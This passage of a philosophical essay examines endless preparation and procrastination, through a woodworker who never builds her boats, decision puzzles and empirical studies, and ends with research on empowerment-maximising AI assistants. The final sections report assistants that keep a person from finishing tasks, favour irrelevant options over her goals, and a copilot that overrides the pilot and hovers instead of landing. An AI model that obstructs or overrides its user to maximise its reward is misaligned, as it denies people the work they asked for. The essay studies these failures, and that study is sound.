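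Philosophers also disagree about why a hard-won success is worth more than an easy one. Portmore argues that what a success adds to a person's welfare depends on how much she sacrificed for it, not on how much effort she put in. So a launch would have benefited a Ruth who gave up holidays and friendships more than the Ruth who would have been in the shed anyway. Launching nothing would also have been worse for the Ruth who made those sacrifices, if wasted sacrifice matters as much as rewarded sacrifice.

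*Giving Your Life Meaning*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, takes the harshest view of unfinished projects. It holds that a person who devotes her life to an aim gives her life a purpose whether or not she succeeds, but gives it meaning only if she does. Ruth's sixty years would then have had a purpose but no meaning. That seems too strict, since a scientist who died a month before she would have found a cure would have had no more meaning in her life than one who never got near it. Bradford can say that both achieved something, though neither had the further good of success.

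### Are children only preparing?

Adults often treat childhood as preparation for adulthood. If preparation were good only for what it leads to, a happy child who died at ten would have gained almost nothing from her life, and few parents could believe that.

In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked schooling that sacrifices the present to an uncertain future. He thought that at most half of the children of his time lived to adolescence, so tutors were making children miserable for the sake of a happiness that many would never reach. Rousseau says that if a boy dies after a full childhood, his parents will grieve his death but won't also have to grieve over how he lived.

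Seneca had complained about adults in much the same way, but Rousseau's case is stronger because children don't choose to give up the present for an uncertain future. A woman who practises scales through her twenties has at least decided that a place in an orchestra is worth the risk. But Rousseau wasn't against preparing children. He carefully designed Emile's free and active childhood, partly because he thought it would produce a better man than early lessons would. He could therefore recommend it without deciding how much of its value lay in the childhood and how much in the man.

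In a 2015 chapter on the "intrinsic goods of childhood", Anca Gheaus accepts that childhood is valuable in itself but rejects the claim that some things are good only for children. Children may have better access than adults to unstructured time and carefree play, but she thinks these would be good for adults too. Patrick Tomlin asks whether children are more like saplings or caterpillars. If they are like saplings, the same things are good for them as for adults, and they simply have more growing to do. If they are like caterpillars, a good childhood may be quite unlike a good adulthood.

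On either picture, a childhood can go well without leading anywhere. This supports endless preparation less than it may seem to, because a child's activities can have goals of their own. Suppose an eight-year-old girl spends an afternoon damming a stream. She learns something about water that may be useful if she becomes an engineer, but she is doing it to stop the stream, and by teatime she has either succeeded or failed. Rousseau objected to afternoons that adults plan for the benefit of someone the child may never become.

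Childhood also differs from Ruth's life in that Ruth set out to build boats, while the girl hasn't set out to become an adult, so nobody would describe the girl's death at ten as the failure of a project.

### Setting out

Stevenson had little patience with people who only get ready. In "Æs Triplex", an essay in the same collection as "El Dorado", he mocks those who guard their health so carefully that they never use it, and compares them to someone who keeps a photographic plate in a dark room. He advises his readers to begin a big book even if the doctor won't promise them a year. He says that anyone who has meant good work with their whole heart has done good work, even if they die before they can sign it. That may comfort the family of the Ruth who died the week before she meant to start, but it doesn't help the Ruth who waited forty-five years, because she only got ready, like the people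 he mocks.

The difference between pursuing a thing and being ready for it is whether the work leads to a next step that can go wrong, not how much work a person does. A builder who sharpens a chisel on Monday to cut a joint on Tuesday is pursuing a boat, although sharpening is also preparation. If the plank splits or the frame is crooked, she has to change what she does. A woman who sharpens the same chisel every Saturday for thirty years keeps a boat possible without bringing it any closer. She can't fail at building it, because nothing she does tests her plans.

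This matters for most of the arguments for pursuit. Frankfurt thinks useful work is good in itself because it is useful, and that people need something genuinely useful to do. Ruth's classes were useful while she was learning. Once her tools were sharp and her oak was dry, more sharpening was useful only if she was going to build boats. Bradford values difficulty, but keeping up a skill is much easier than acquiring it. MacIntyre's seekers learn what they want by meeting obstacles, but Ruth avoided them.

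Setiya has more to offer Ruth. Woodworking is an atelic activity, complete on any Saturday she does it, and she can value it without ever having a boat. This is a good defence of the version of Ruth who enjoyed every day, provided she valued the woodwork itself. But in that case she was hardly preparing. She had a hobby that she described as getting ready, and it had small arrivals, such as a joint closing tight.

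The Ruth who kept finding reasons to wait can't say this, because she spent her Saturdays thinking about the boats. She did hope to build them, and Stevenson calls a hope a possession as solid as a landed estate. But she could enjoy that hope only while she believed she would begin. If she had admitted at sixty that she never would, she would have had no reason to sharpen the chisels on Saturdays for the next twenty years.

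## How can every delay look reasonable when never finishing is the worst result?

On any given Saturday, the Ruth who waited could have given a sensible reason for not starting yet. Another winter would dry the oak, more practice would help her cut tighter joints, and one winter is a small part of a life. After forty-five years she had no boat, but if each reason was good, it is hard to say when she went wrong. Philosophers and economists have studied simpler cases with the same structure, in which anyone can check each step.

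### A wine that always improves

The philosopher John Pollock proposed one such case in 1983. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints his description of EverBetter Wine, which goes on improving forever, and his question of when we should drink it. Suppose that drinking the bottle on day n is worth n/(n+1). It is worth 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 0.9 on the ninth and 0.99 on the ninety-ninth. Waiting from day n to the next day adds

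(n+1)/(n+2) − n/(n+1) = 1/((n+1)(n+2))

which is always more than zero. So a drinker who compares today with tomorrow will always leave the cork in. But then she never drinks the wine, which is worth 0 to her, less than the worst glass she could have had.

Her arithmetic is correct, but on day 9 she can get tomorrow's 10/11 only if she will drink tomorrow. If she will keep waiting because of the same comparison, waiting today is worth nothing and she should drink now. If she can trust herself to drink tomorrow, she should wait. No day is the best one to choose, because drinking a day later is always better.

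People don't live forever, and this changes the problem. Suppose that each day brings a 1 in 10,000 chance that she loses the bottle, because it breaks or because she dies. On day n, waiting another day is worthwhile only if 1/(n+1)² is greater than the daily risk, which stops being true on day 99. Seneca warned that the future is in Fortune's hands, and taking that risk into account removes the paradox because there is now a best day to drink the wine. But this does little for someone who fails to notice small risks. On day 999, waiting one more day improves the wine by about one part in a million and carries a risk of loss a hundred times greater, but both figures are too small to worry anyone.

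The puzzle can arise even when the gains from waiting aren't small. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of his day in Hell, God offers him the same deal again. He accepts that and every later offer, so he stays in Hell forever while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

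### What waiting costs

Economists have a standard way to decide how long to wait when waiting has both benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a woman has the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, K, whenever she likes, and the right never expires. The asset is now worth S. If S is above K, she could buy today and gain S − K. But the value may go up, and if it goes down she needn't buy, so waiting can make sense even when buying would already be profitable. While she waits, she loses the income the asset would have brought her, which we can write as a yearly rate, d.

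Suppose she decides to buy when the asset's value reaches some higher level, S*. If s is its volatility (how much the value fluctuates in a typical year) and r is the interest rate, then a dollar paid to her at that moment is worth (S/S*)^b today, where b is the positive root of

0.5 s²b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − r = 0

Her plan is worth (S* − K) × (S/S*)^b. A higher S* means a bigger profit that comes later, and the best balance between the two is

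S* = K × b/(b − 1)

With s = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the results are:

| Yearly income lost by waiting (d) | b | Buy when the asset is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.11 | 1.3K |
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.9K |
| 1% | 1.16 | 7.3K |
| 0 | 1 | Never |

Some delay is sensible. In 1986, Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel applied this reasoning to companies' investments and found that, with reasonable figures, a company should wait until a project is worth about twice what it costs. But the right threshold depends heavily on d. Someone who puts d at 1% when it is really 5% will wait until the asset is worth 7.3K instead of 1.9K. If its value grew by 4% a year, that mistake would add about 35 years to the wait.

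When d is zero, b equals 1 and no level is high enough to make buying better than waiting. If she plans to buy when the asset is worth n + 1 times K, her plan is worth S × n/(n+1), so each higher target is better than the last, just as each later day is better for the wine. But if she never buys, she gets nothing from the asset. An investor can avoid this by selling the right to somebody else at a good price, but Ruth couldn't sell her chance to build a boat.

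In a life, d stands for the goods a person can get only by living now. For Ruth, these included the years of boatbuilding and the launches she could have had. A father who keeps putting off a camping trip with his six-year-old has a high d, because she won't be six for long. Money in a savings account has a d close to zero, which may be why people who are careful with money find it easy to wait for everything else too. An adviser, human or software, that counts the value of keeping options open but leaves out d will always recommend waiting.

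The possibility of death limits the wait even if nothing else does. If the right has a 2% chance of lapsing each year, the last term in the equation becomes r + 0.02 instead of r. With d at zero, she should now buy at 4.8K, a high threshold, instead of waiting forever.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect. With d at 5%, raising s from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 1.9K to 3.3K, because waiting brings new information. A woman of twenty who isn't sure she can learn joinery should find out before she rents a shed. By fifty, Ruth had the money and the skill, and she would have learned very little from another year in the shed. She no longer had this reason to wait, and each year she had fewer years left in which to build.

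The formula is only a rough guide to lives. It treats d as fixed, though the loss from waiting usually grows as people get older, and it measures everything on a single scale. Still, it gives a useful test for someone who says she is keeping her options open. She should be able to name what she is losing in the meantime and what she expects to find out.

### When no single delay matters

Ruth might have answered that losing one Saturday made no difference. She would have finished the same boats whether she began this week or next, so as far as she could tell, d was zero each time she considered it.

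The philosopher Warren Quinn turned this thought into a puzzle about a person who wears a device that gives constant electric shocks. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a version in which she earns $100,000 each time she turns a dial up by one setting. Each setting feels the same as the one before, or almost the same, so the money seems worth it each time. She can never turn the dial down, and she must wear the device more or less for ever. But at the highest settings she is in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money, and even pay extra, to go back to the start.

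The obvious reply is that some turns must have been bad deals. If a thousand turns together do more harm than good, then so does the average turn, even if she can't feel the harm. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defend a more careful version of this reply. Suppose she tries the settings many times in different orders and describes her pain each time. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. She should treat this as evidence that the next one hurts slightly more, and eventually the money will no longer be worth the extra pain.

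Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They also offer a different example, in which each cigarette has the same tiny, independent chance of causing a mutation that leads to cancer. If the first cigarette is worth the risk, so is every later one. On the standard theory of rational choice, a person with stable preferences should therefore either always smoke or never smoke. But someone who smokes a few and then stops, to avoid endangering her life unduly, doesn't seem irrational.

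They conclude that the trouble comes from what they call *vague projects*, such as writing a book, which have no definite point of completion and no particular step that is necessary. An author who puts down the newspaper one Sunday to get back to work would still have finished her book if she had read one more article. But if she had read another article every time she preferred to, she would never have finished it.

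Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* describes Mary, who wants to run a marathon but at each moment would rather sing than go for a run. One more second of singing never makes a noticeable difference to her training. But if she sings at every moment, she will never be fit to run the marathon, which she would prefer to any amount of singing. Tenenbaum holds that Mary has then acted irrationally even if none of her momentary choices was irrational. He and Raffman call this *top-down irrationality*. At each moment she may either do what she most prefers or work on her project, but over the whole period she has to choose the project often enough.

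If Ruth needs to buy milk on the way home and has passed six of the seven shops on the road, she has to stop at the seventh. But no Saturday was the last one on which she could have begun, or if there was one, she couldn't have recognised it.

This may prove less than Tenenbaum and Raffman think. In the ancient paradox of the heap, or *sorites*, removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, which implies that a heap can have no grains. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if vague projects only produce more examples of this paradox, they give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice, and that the argument for revising it fails even for the self-torturer. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that each turn of the dial satisfies her preferences better than stopping does, but denies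 that she always ought to turn it.

Between fifty and eighty, Ruth had 1,560 Saturdays in the shed. If a boat takes 100 of them, she had time for fifteen boats, and each Saturday she spent turning timber used up about a hundredth of the time needed to build one. So "it costs nothing" was false on average. But we can't work out from this which Saturday she should have started on, and here Tenenbaum and Raffman seem right, because hundreds of Saturdays would have done equally well. Everyone in this debate can agree that it was a mistake to go thirty years without starting.

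But it was a mistake only because she still wanted the boats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* sets aside people who change so much that they have no lasting concerns for their choices to serve. The puzzling cases are people whose concerns last but whose choices keep serving those concerns badly.

### Relying on a later self

Ruth was also sure she would begin eventually. Researchers in *agent foundations*, who study how an ideal reasoner would think and act, have found that this sort of confidence can support itself even if nobody ever acts.

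*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a program that can rewrite its own code, but makes a change only after proving that it is at least as good as a safe default. The program's goal is for a certain button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing and face the same choice again. The argument for doing nothing is simple. At the next step, the program will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the program doesn't need to press it now. But the same argument applies at every step, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

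The argument relies on the program trusting whatever its later self proves. Löb's theorem shows that this trust is too strong. If a formal system can prove, for every statement, "if this system can prove this statement, it is true", then it can prove every statement, including false ones. A program without this trust can't make the argument, so it presses the button. But it also can't justify harmless changes to its own code, because it can't rely on the changed version to reason properly.

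One partial solution is to make later rewards count for less. If pressing the button at step n is worth 0.99 to the power n, its value falls smoothly towards zero as n grows, and a promise to press it some day is worth very little. In the original problem the value jumps, because pressing after a billion steps is worth as much as pressing now, while never pressing is worth nothing. A comment in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that removing such jumps would probably allow a proof that the agent acts optimally. Pollock's wine has the same jump, from values close to 1 down to 0.

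People also rely on their later selves in this way, though they don't reason by formal proof. Every spring, Ruth could tell herself that next spring she would either start or have a good reason not to. Unlike the program, she could look back over many years and see what her later selves had done.

### Saving pleasures for later

One might expect people to put off only unpleasant things. In *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010), the marketing researchers Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy found that they put off pleasant ones too. They gave 64 undergraduates certificates for a treat at a café. Half the certificates were good for three weeks and half for two months. People given longer expected to be more likely to use theirs, but the opposite happened:

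| Certificate | Used it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 10 of 32 | 31% |
| Two months | 2 of 32 | 6% |

The numbers are small, but if the length of time made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about two of every hundred experiments. Students with two months had all the days the others had plus more than a month, so if everyone went as soon as it was convenient, those students should have been at least as likely to go. Some probably forgot. According to *#80 Someday Never Comes*, a summary of the research, Shu and Gneezy concluded that people postpone because they expect to have more time later. They also found that two-week visitors to a city saw more of its sights on average than people who had lived there for a year, and that people were less likely to use free cinema tickets with later expiry dates.

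People seem to wait longest with the things they value most. When the presenter of Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme about business, asked Shu whether she would be more inclined to save a $100 gift certificate than a $25 one, she answered "Absolutely". She admitted that she also saves good wine, at the risk that it will go off. In her research with Marissa Sharif, according to UCLA Anderson Review, people kept "special" bottles, which cost $93 on average, for an average of two years. Some wine improves with age, so keeping it could be sensible. The same research has better evidence from golf balls, which don't improve in the box. More than three dozen golfers said they took about a year to use a box of high-end balls, compared with four to six months for ordinary ones. They did use them eventually, though, and saving the best balls for the best rounds does no harm if those rounds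 come.

A long wait can also make people more reluctant to end it. In five experiments by Hagen and O'Brien, in *Lost time undermines return behavior*, the longer it had been since people last did something they enjoyed, the more they put off doing it again, partly because they wanted their return to be "extra special" to make up for the wait. This is worse than the case of Pollock's wine, which improves each day, because here waiting raises the standard for the occasion without improving the thing itself. After thirty years of preparation, Ruth may have felt that her first boat had to be magnificent, though at thirty-five a plain dinghy would have delighted her.

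In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that people tended to regret putting work before pleasure more as time passed. Students just back from a winter break tended to regret not having studied or earned more. When they looked back on the previous year's break, they were more likely to regret not having had more fun. Alumni looking back forty years regretted their lack of fun even more strongly. Kivetz and Keinan think this is because guilt about enjoying oneself fades quickly, while the feeling of having missed out lasts.

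This should worry people who always choose the sensible thing, but it doesn't show that they chose wrongly. An alumnus remembers the ski trip he turned down and may have no idea how much the studying contributed to his career. His regret is a judgement he makes at one moment about a distant period of his life, and people are not very accurate even about a minute of cold water they have just been through. His regret also concerns pleasures he gave up for work, whereas Ruth gave up her boats for more time in the shed.

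### Deadlines

A deadline creates a best day to open the wine. If the bottle will turn to vinegar after day 30, that day is day 30, when the wine is worth 30/31, or about 0.97. The drinker loses very little by opening it then, and she no longer risks getting nothing. The certificates with the shorter deadline seem to have worked the same way, though 22 of the 32 students who had them still didn't get their treat.

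Most projects have no expiry date, so people have to invent one. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found that students with costly tasks to finish had a robust demand for self-imposed deadlines. This suggests that the students expected to put things off. The demand doesn't show that such deadlines work, and they might not, because on the evening before a deadline she can move, the wine drinker has the same reason to wait another day as she had every other evening.

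Arntzenius and colleagues therefore think it matters whether people can bind themselves. If the man in Purgatory could commit himself to accepting exactly 100 offers, he would spend 100 days in Hell and 200 in Heaven. He would do better still with 101, so there is no best number to commit to, but any number would be far better than an eternity in Hell. In their view, someone who can't bind himself may do terribly without making an irrational choice.

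Ruth could have committed herself by taking a deposit from a customer and agreeing on a launch date. Breaking that promise would have lost her money and embarrassed her, as well as delaying the boat another spring. But the commitment might also have forced her to launch a boat she wasn't proud of, or to build one the year her mother was ill. By the reasoning about options, losing the freedom to wait matters a lot while she still has much to learn and little once she doesn't, so a deadline would have been a poor idea at twenty-two but a good one at fifty.

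### Plans judged as wholes

Another remedy is to stop judging each delay by itself. Pollock, who posed the wine puzzle, later argued in *Against Optimality* that people should choose between plans, and that a single action is rational when it belongs to a good plan. He imagines having to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. If he compares single trips, the best may be to carry both loads at once and risk breaking the springs, because a trip with only the gold leaves the silver behind. But a plan to make two trips is better than any single trip. Similarly, sharpening a chisel is worth doing as part of a plan that includes using it.

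Pollock doesn't think people should look for the best plan, because there usually isn't one. Anyone can improve on a plan by adding something worthwhile. He recommends adopting a good overall plan and changing it when a better one turns up.

It is less clear how a plan gives someone a reason to stop when continuing looks better. The philosopher Michael Bratman suggests that the self-torturer should decide in advance to stop at, say, setting 25. If she is tempted to continue when she gets there, she should ask what would happen if she did. If she expects to continue to the last setting and regret it, she has a reason to keep to her plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person should expect that, since she could go on to 26, which is still bearable, and stop there with another $100,000.

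They are right about perfectly rational people, but Bratman's advice is better for people with a record like Ruth's. Each year she planned to practise until spring and then start, which was an excellent plan taken as a whole. Each spring she replaced it with the same plan for the following year. Judging plans as wholes wouldn't have helped her unless she also asked how likely she was to carry them out.

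Suppose she has postponed starting in all twenty springs so far. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a rough estimate of 1 in 22 for her chance of starting next spring. If a boat she began today would be worth 10 points to her, and one she began next spring would be worth 11, then waiting until spring is worth 11/22, or half a point, plus a little for the chance that she starts later still. Waiting looked better only because she compared 11 with 10 and ignored the chance that she wouldn't start.

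This also makes it less important to settle whether a series of choices can be irrational when no single choice in it is. Arntzenius and colleagues reject that idea because people face one decision at a time, and a rule about the whole series wouldn't motivate them. But someone who takes her own record into account can see, when deciding on a single Saturday, that she should start.

### Settling for good enough

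*Satisficing* is choosing an option because it is good enough, even though you know you could find a better one. In Tenenbaum's example, a man buys a pair of shoes in the second shop he visits. A friend points out that Toronto has dozens of other shoe shops and that he could probably find a nicer, cheaper pair. He replies that the pair he bought is good enough, which seems reasonable.

Critics say that he is really maximising, because he also values his time and would rather have coffee with a friend than visit more shops. Another of Tenenbaum's examples supports them. It is reasonable to sell a house for $150,000 instead of holding out for more, but it would be absurd to take $150,000 from a buyer who offers a choice between that and $160,000. So being good enough isn't always a sufficient reason to choose something. The seller who doesn't hold out also avoids months of worry.

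Tenenbaum replies that projects such as Mary's often have nothing to maximise. Her wishes to sing and to run a marathon don't determine an ideal number of hours for each, so she can't find a best division and can only do enough of both.

A drinker who insists on the best possible day never drinks the wine. If she decides that 0.99 is good enough, she drinks it on day 99 and gives up at most 0.01 by not waiting longer. She has no principled reason to choose 0.99 over 0.999, which she would reach on day 999, but she only needs to pick some figure below 1 and keep to it.

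A standard is easier to keep to when it comes from what the preparation is for. Ruth's joints had to be tight enough to keep the water out, and her savings had to cover the oak and the rent. She could have written down both requirements at twenty and checked them every year, and she would have met them long before she was eighty. If she had instead asked each year whether she could still improve, the answer would always have been yes. Hagen and O'Brien's results are a reason to set the standard early, since people who have already waited a long time may set it too high.

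Passing the test wouldn't have made Ruth begin. On Tenenbaum's account, "good enough" permits people to stop looking for something better, but she could have had that permission for thirty years and gone on sharpening chisels. The customer with the deposit would still have been useful in getting her to start.

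## What does an assistant that protects a person's options do to unfinished tasks?

A customer with a deposit would have pushed Ruth towards launching one particular boat. Some AI researchers have designed assistants that instead help a person by keeping as many outcomes as possible within reach, without knowing or trying to find out what the person wants.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues explain in *AvE* (2020) that the more obvious design, an assistant that infers a person's goal from her actions and helps her reach it, goes wrong when people act unpredictably or when the real goal isn't on the assistant's list of candidates. In their example, a robot operates four doors, and it infers that a person wants to go through door B when she wants C. A robot that tried to increase what she could do would open both B and C. Opening the other two wouldn't help her,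 because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues also want to leave the person in charge. If heavy objects block a corridor, a robot could carry her through it or move the objects so she can walk. They prefer the second kind of help, which they call assistance via empowerment (AvE).

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew to explain its appeal. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't thought about when they might need it. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a stand-in for preparedness, which they treat as a sign that an animal is likely to survive and reproduce. So empowerment measures how ready someone is to act,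 whether or not she ever does.

### Influence in bits

Empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between a person's sequences of actions, A, and the states they lead to, S. Mutual information is how much you learn about where she ends up by finding out what she did:

empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about where she will end up, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know her actions. The maximum is over every way she could choose her actions.

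Suppose she has four buttons, each of which opens a door to a different room. If she presses them equally often, H(S) is 2 bits. Knowing which button she pressed removes all the uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the wiring is broken and a random door opens no matter which button she presses, H(S) is still 2 bits, but so is H(S | A), and her empowerment is zero. She may end up in any of the rooms, but she can't choose which. If each button works nine times in ten and otherwise opens one of the other doors at random, her empowerment is 1.37 bits.

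When each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states she can reach. In the mazes that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. In two moves it can reach 13 squares from the middle of an open floor, which gives log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, but only 6 from a corner, which gives 2.58 bits.

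The measure depends only on what she could do. If she presses the same button every day of her life, her empowerment is still 2 bits.

### A hall with four exits

Suppose a woman is in a hall with four exits, each leading to a different room. Entering a room completes her task, and she then stays there. At each step in the hall she could reach any of the four rooms, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Once she is in a room, nothing she does makes any difference, so it is 0. Her assistant's score is the sum of her empowerment over ten steps. It scores 2 if it lets her leave at the first step and 20 if it keeps her in the hall throughout.

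Every extra step in the hall adds 2 bits, so delaying her always scores higher than letting her go, just as another day of waiting always improves Pollock's wine. Making later rewards count for less helped the program with the button, but it doesn't help here because this assistant is rewarded for every step of waiting, not just once at the end. If each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, keeping her in the hall still scores 13, while letting her leave scores 2.

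Like the final room, any state that an agent can't leave or change has zero empowerment, according to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), so an agent that maximises its own empowerment should avoid such states and paths that are likely to narrow its options. That makes sense for an animal, and Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death. But completing a task can also leave an agent with nothing more to do, and that state gets the same score as death. Salge and colleagues warn that a program that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that leaves it with little influence.

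Velleman's objection to counting the value of means separately from the value of their ends applies to this assistant. Being able to reach four rooms is valuable mainly because the woman may want to be in one of them, but the assistant scores that ability again at every step and gives no credit when she uses it.

The definition of empowerment doesn't require adding up bits over time, though. If the assistant scored her influence only once, at the start, the hall would be worth 2 bits however soon she left, and the assistant would have no reason to delay her. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, get a similar result for a robot that has to carry out one of two orders. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment only in the state where she gives the order would have no reason to ask for confirmation, and if it discounted later outcomes it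 would obey at once. But assistants often learn by trial and error from a reward that arrives at every step, and Du and colleagues include the person's empowerment in that reward.

### Locked doors and light switches

A designer might object that the assistant can't score 20. If it locks all four exits, the woman can reach only the hall, and her empowerment falls to zero. The assistant gets its 2 bits a step only by counting what she could do if it didn't interfere.

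This objection is right, and accounting for the assistant's interference would fix the simplest version of the problem. But Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant can prefer to block every goal even when the measure does this. In their example, a person has three steps and four possible goals. One assistant lets her reach any goal. She can reach one of the four at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. The other assistant blocks all four goals but gives her a board of seven switches. At each step she can flip one or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.

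So the assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the switches, even though none of her goals involves them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the gap can be as large as you like if there are enough switches or time. They score only the starting state, so the result doesn't depend on adding up bits over time.

The proof doesn't show how often real assistants face such a choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues chose switches that are irrelevant to every goal in their example, which leaves out the goal of someone who enjoys flipping them. Still, most surroundings contain many things a person could change but doesn't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention the position of every dust particle in a room that people only want to be clean.

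### Clearing a path

Du and colleagues first tested their idea on a small grid, where a simulated person tries to walk to a goal square but is surrounded by blocks too heavy for the person to move. An assistant that can't see the goal can shift the blocks one square at a time. The assistant that maximises empowerment estimates it by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements they end in.

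Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that try to infer the goal from the person's movements. Some choose between two candidate squares and others consider every square on the grid. A trial fails if the person hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table shows the results of 100 trials in each setting, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
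|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from every square | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

Inferring the person's goal worked best when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals. When the list was long or wrong, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. The assistant that maximised empowerment always freed the person but took longer.

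This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful without knowing what someone wants, but it is a weak test of whether the assistant will let them finish, because keeping options open and finishing required the same actions. The assistant could only move blocks, and moving them out of the way both gave the person more places to go and cleared the path to the goal.

The method also did worse on bigger problems. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, repeated the grid test with up to ten blocks instead of two. In the harder versions, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In a simulated kitchen from the cooperative game Overcooked, with a narrow passage between the person and the assistant, AvE scored 5 points and the random assistant scored 69. Myers and colleagues blame the way AvE estimates empowerment from random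 futures, which becomes unreliable when there are many possible futures. They were testing their own replacement for AvE, but that doesn't easily explain why AvE did worse than random movement.

### Landing a spacecraft

In Du and colleagues' other experiment, finishing the task and keeping options open could conflict. They used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. Most beginners crash. An AI copilot shares the controls and earns a reward for landing in the right place. It can't see the flags, so it has to use the last 20 commands to work out where the player is heading.

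One version of the copilot also got a bonus for empowerment. True empowerment took too long to calculate during a game, so at each moment Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random sequences of actions from the lander's current position and measured how widely the final positions varied. They tested weights for this bonus from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001. The bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% for a simulated pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time, but made almost no difference for one that often repeated its last action.

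Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either copilot. People landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also said that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They felt somewhat more in control with it too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Several people said that it steadied the lander but took away some of their sideways control.

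A small bonus for empowerment helped people land, because a slow and stable lander is easier to bring down. Du and colleagues report that raising the bonus's weight made the copilot focus more on stability. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. They add that an assistant that mainly optimises for empowerment can prevent landing altogether.

The way the copilot earns its bonus suggests why. While the lander is in the air, random actions scatter it in different directions. Once it lands, the game ends and the bonuses stop. Suppose, to use invented figures, that landing earns 10 points, running out of time loses 10, and the bonus is 2 points a step, multiplied by a weight. Over a game of 1,000 steps, hovering until time runs out earns 2,000 times the weight, minus 10, while landing immediately earns 10 plus 2 times the weight. Hovering therefore scores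 higher at any weight above about 0.01. In a longer game it would do so at an even lower weight, because there would be more time to collect the bonus.

A perfect copilot would do both, as Ruth meant to, by collecting the bonus for 999 steps and then landing on the last one. A copilot that can't see the flags and shares the controls with a beginner is very unlikely to time it that well.

Du and colleagues don't say how often the copilot's hovering prevented a landing or at what weight it began to. They chose the weight that produced the most landings, so the 20 players never flew with a copilot designed to show the failure. Their account of the failure is an observation from watching many versions of the copilot. The arithmetic makes it believable, but it isn't a measurement.

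### Later tests

Later researchers measured how often a copilot keeps people from landing, but they tested a different kind of copilot. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran a lander study with 17 people. They counted "float" as a separate outcome, meaning neither landing successfully, crashing, nor flying off the screen. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested the same type of copilot with eight people, who each flew 90 times alone and 90 times with the copilot.

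| Outcome | Alone | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% |
| Crashed or flew away | 85.8% | 3.6% |
| Ran out of time without landing | 0.0% | 13.8% |

In about one in seven flights with the copilot, the person never came down, which never happened to anyone flying alone. Most people would still choose the copilot, since flying alone nearly always ended in a crash.

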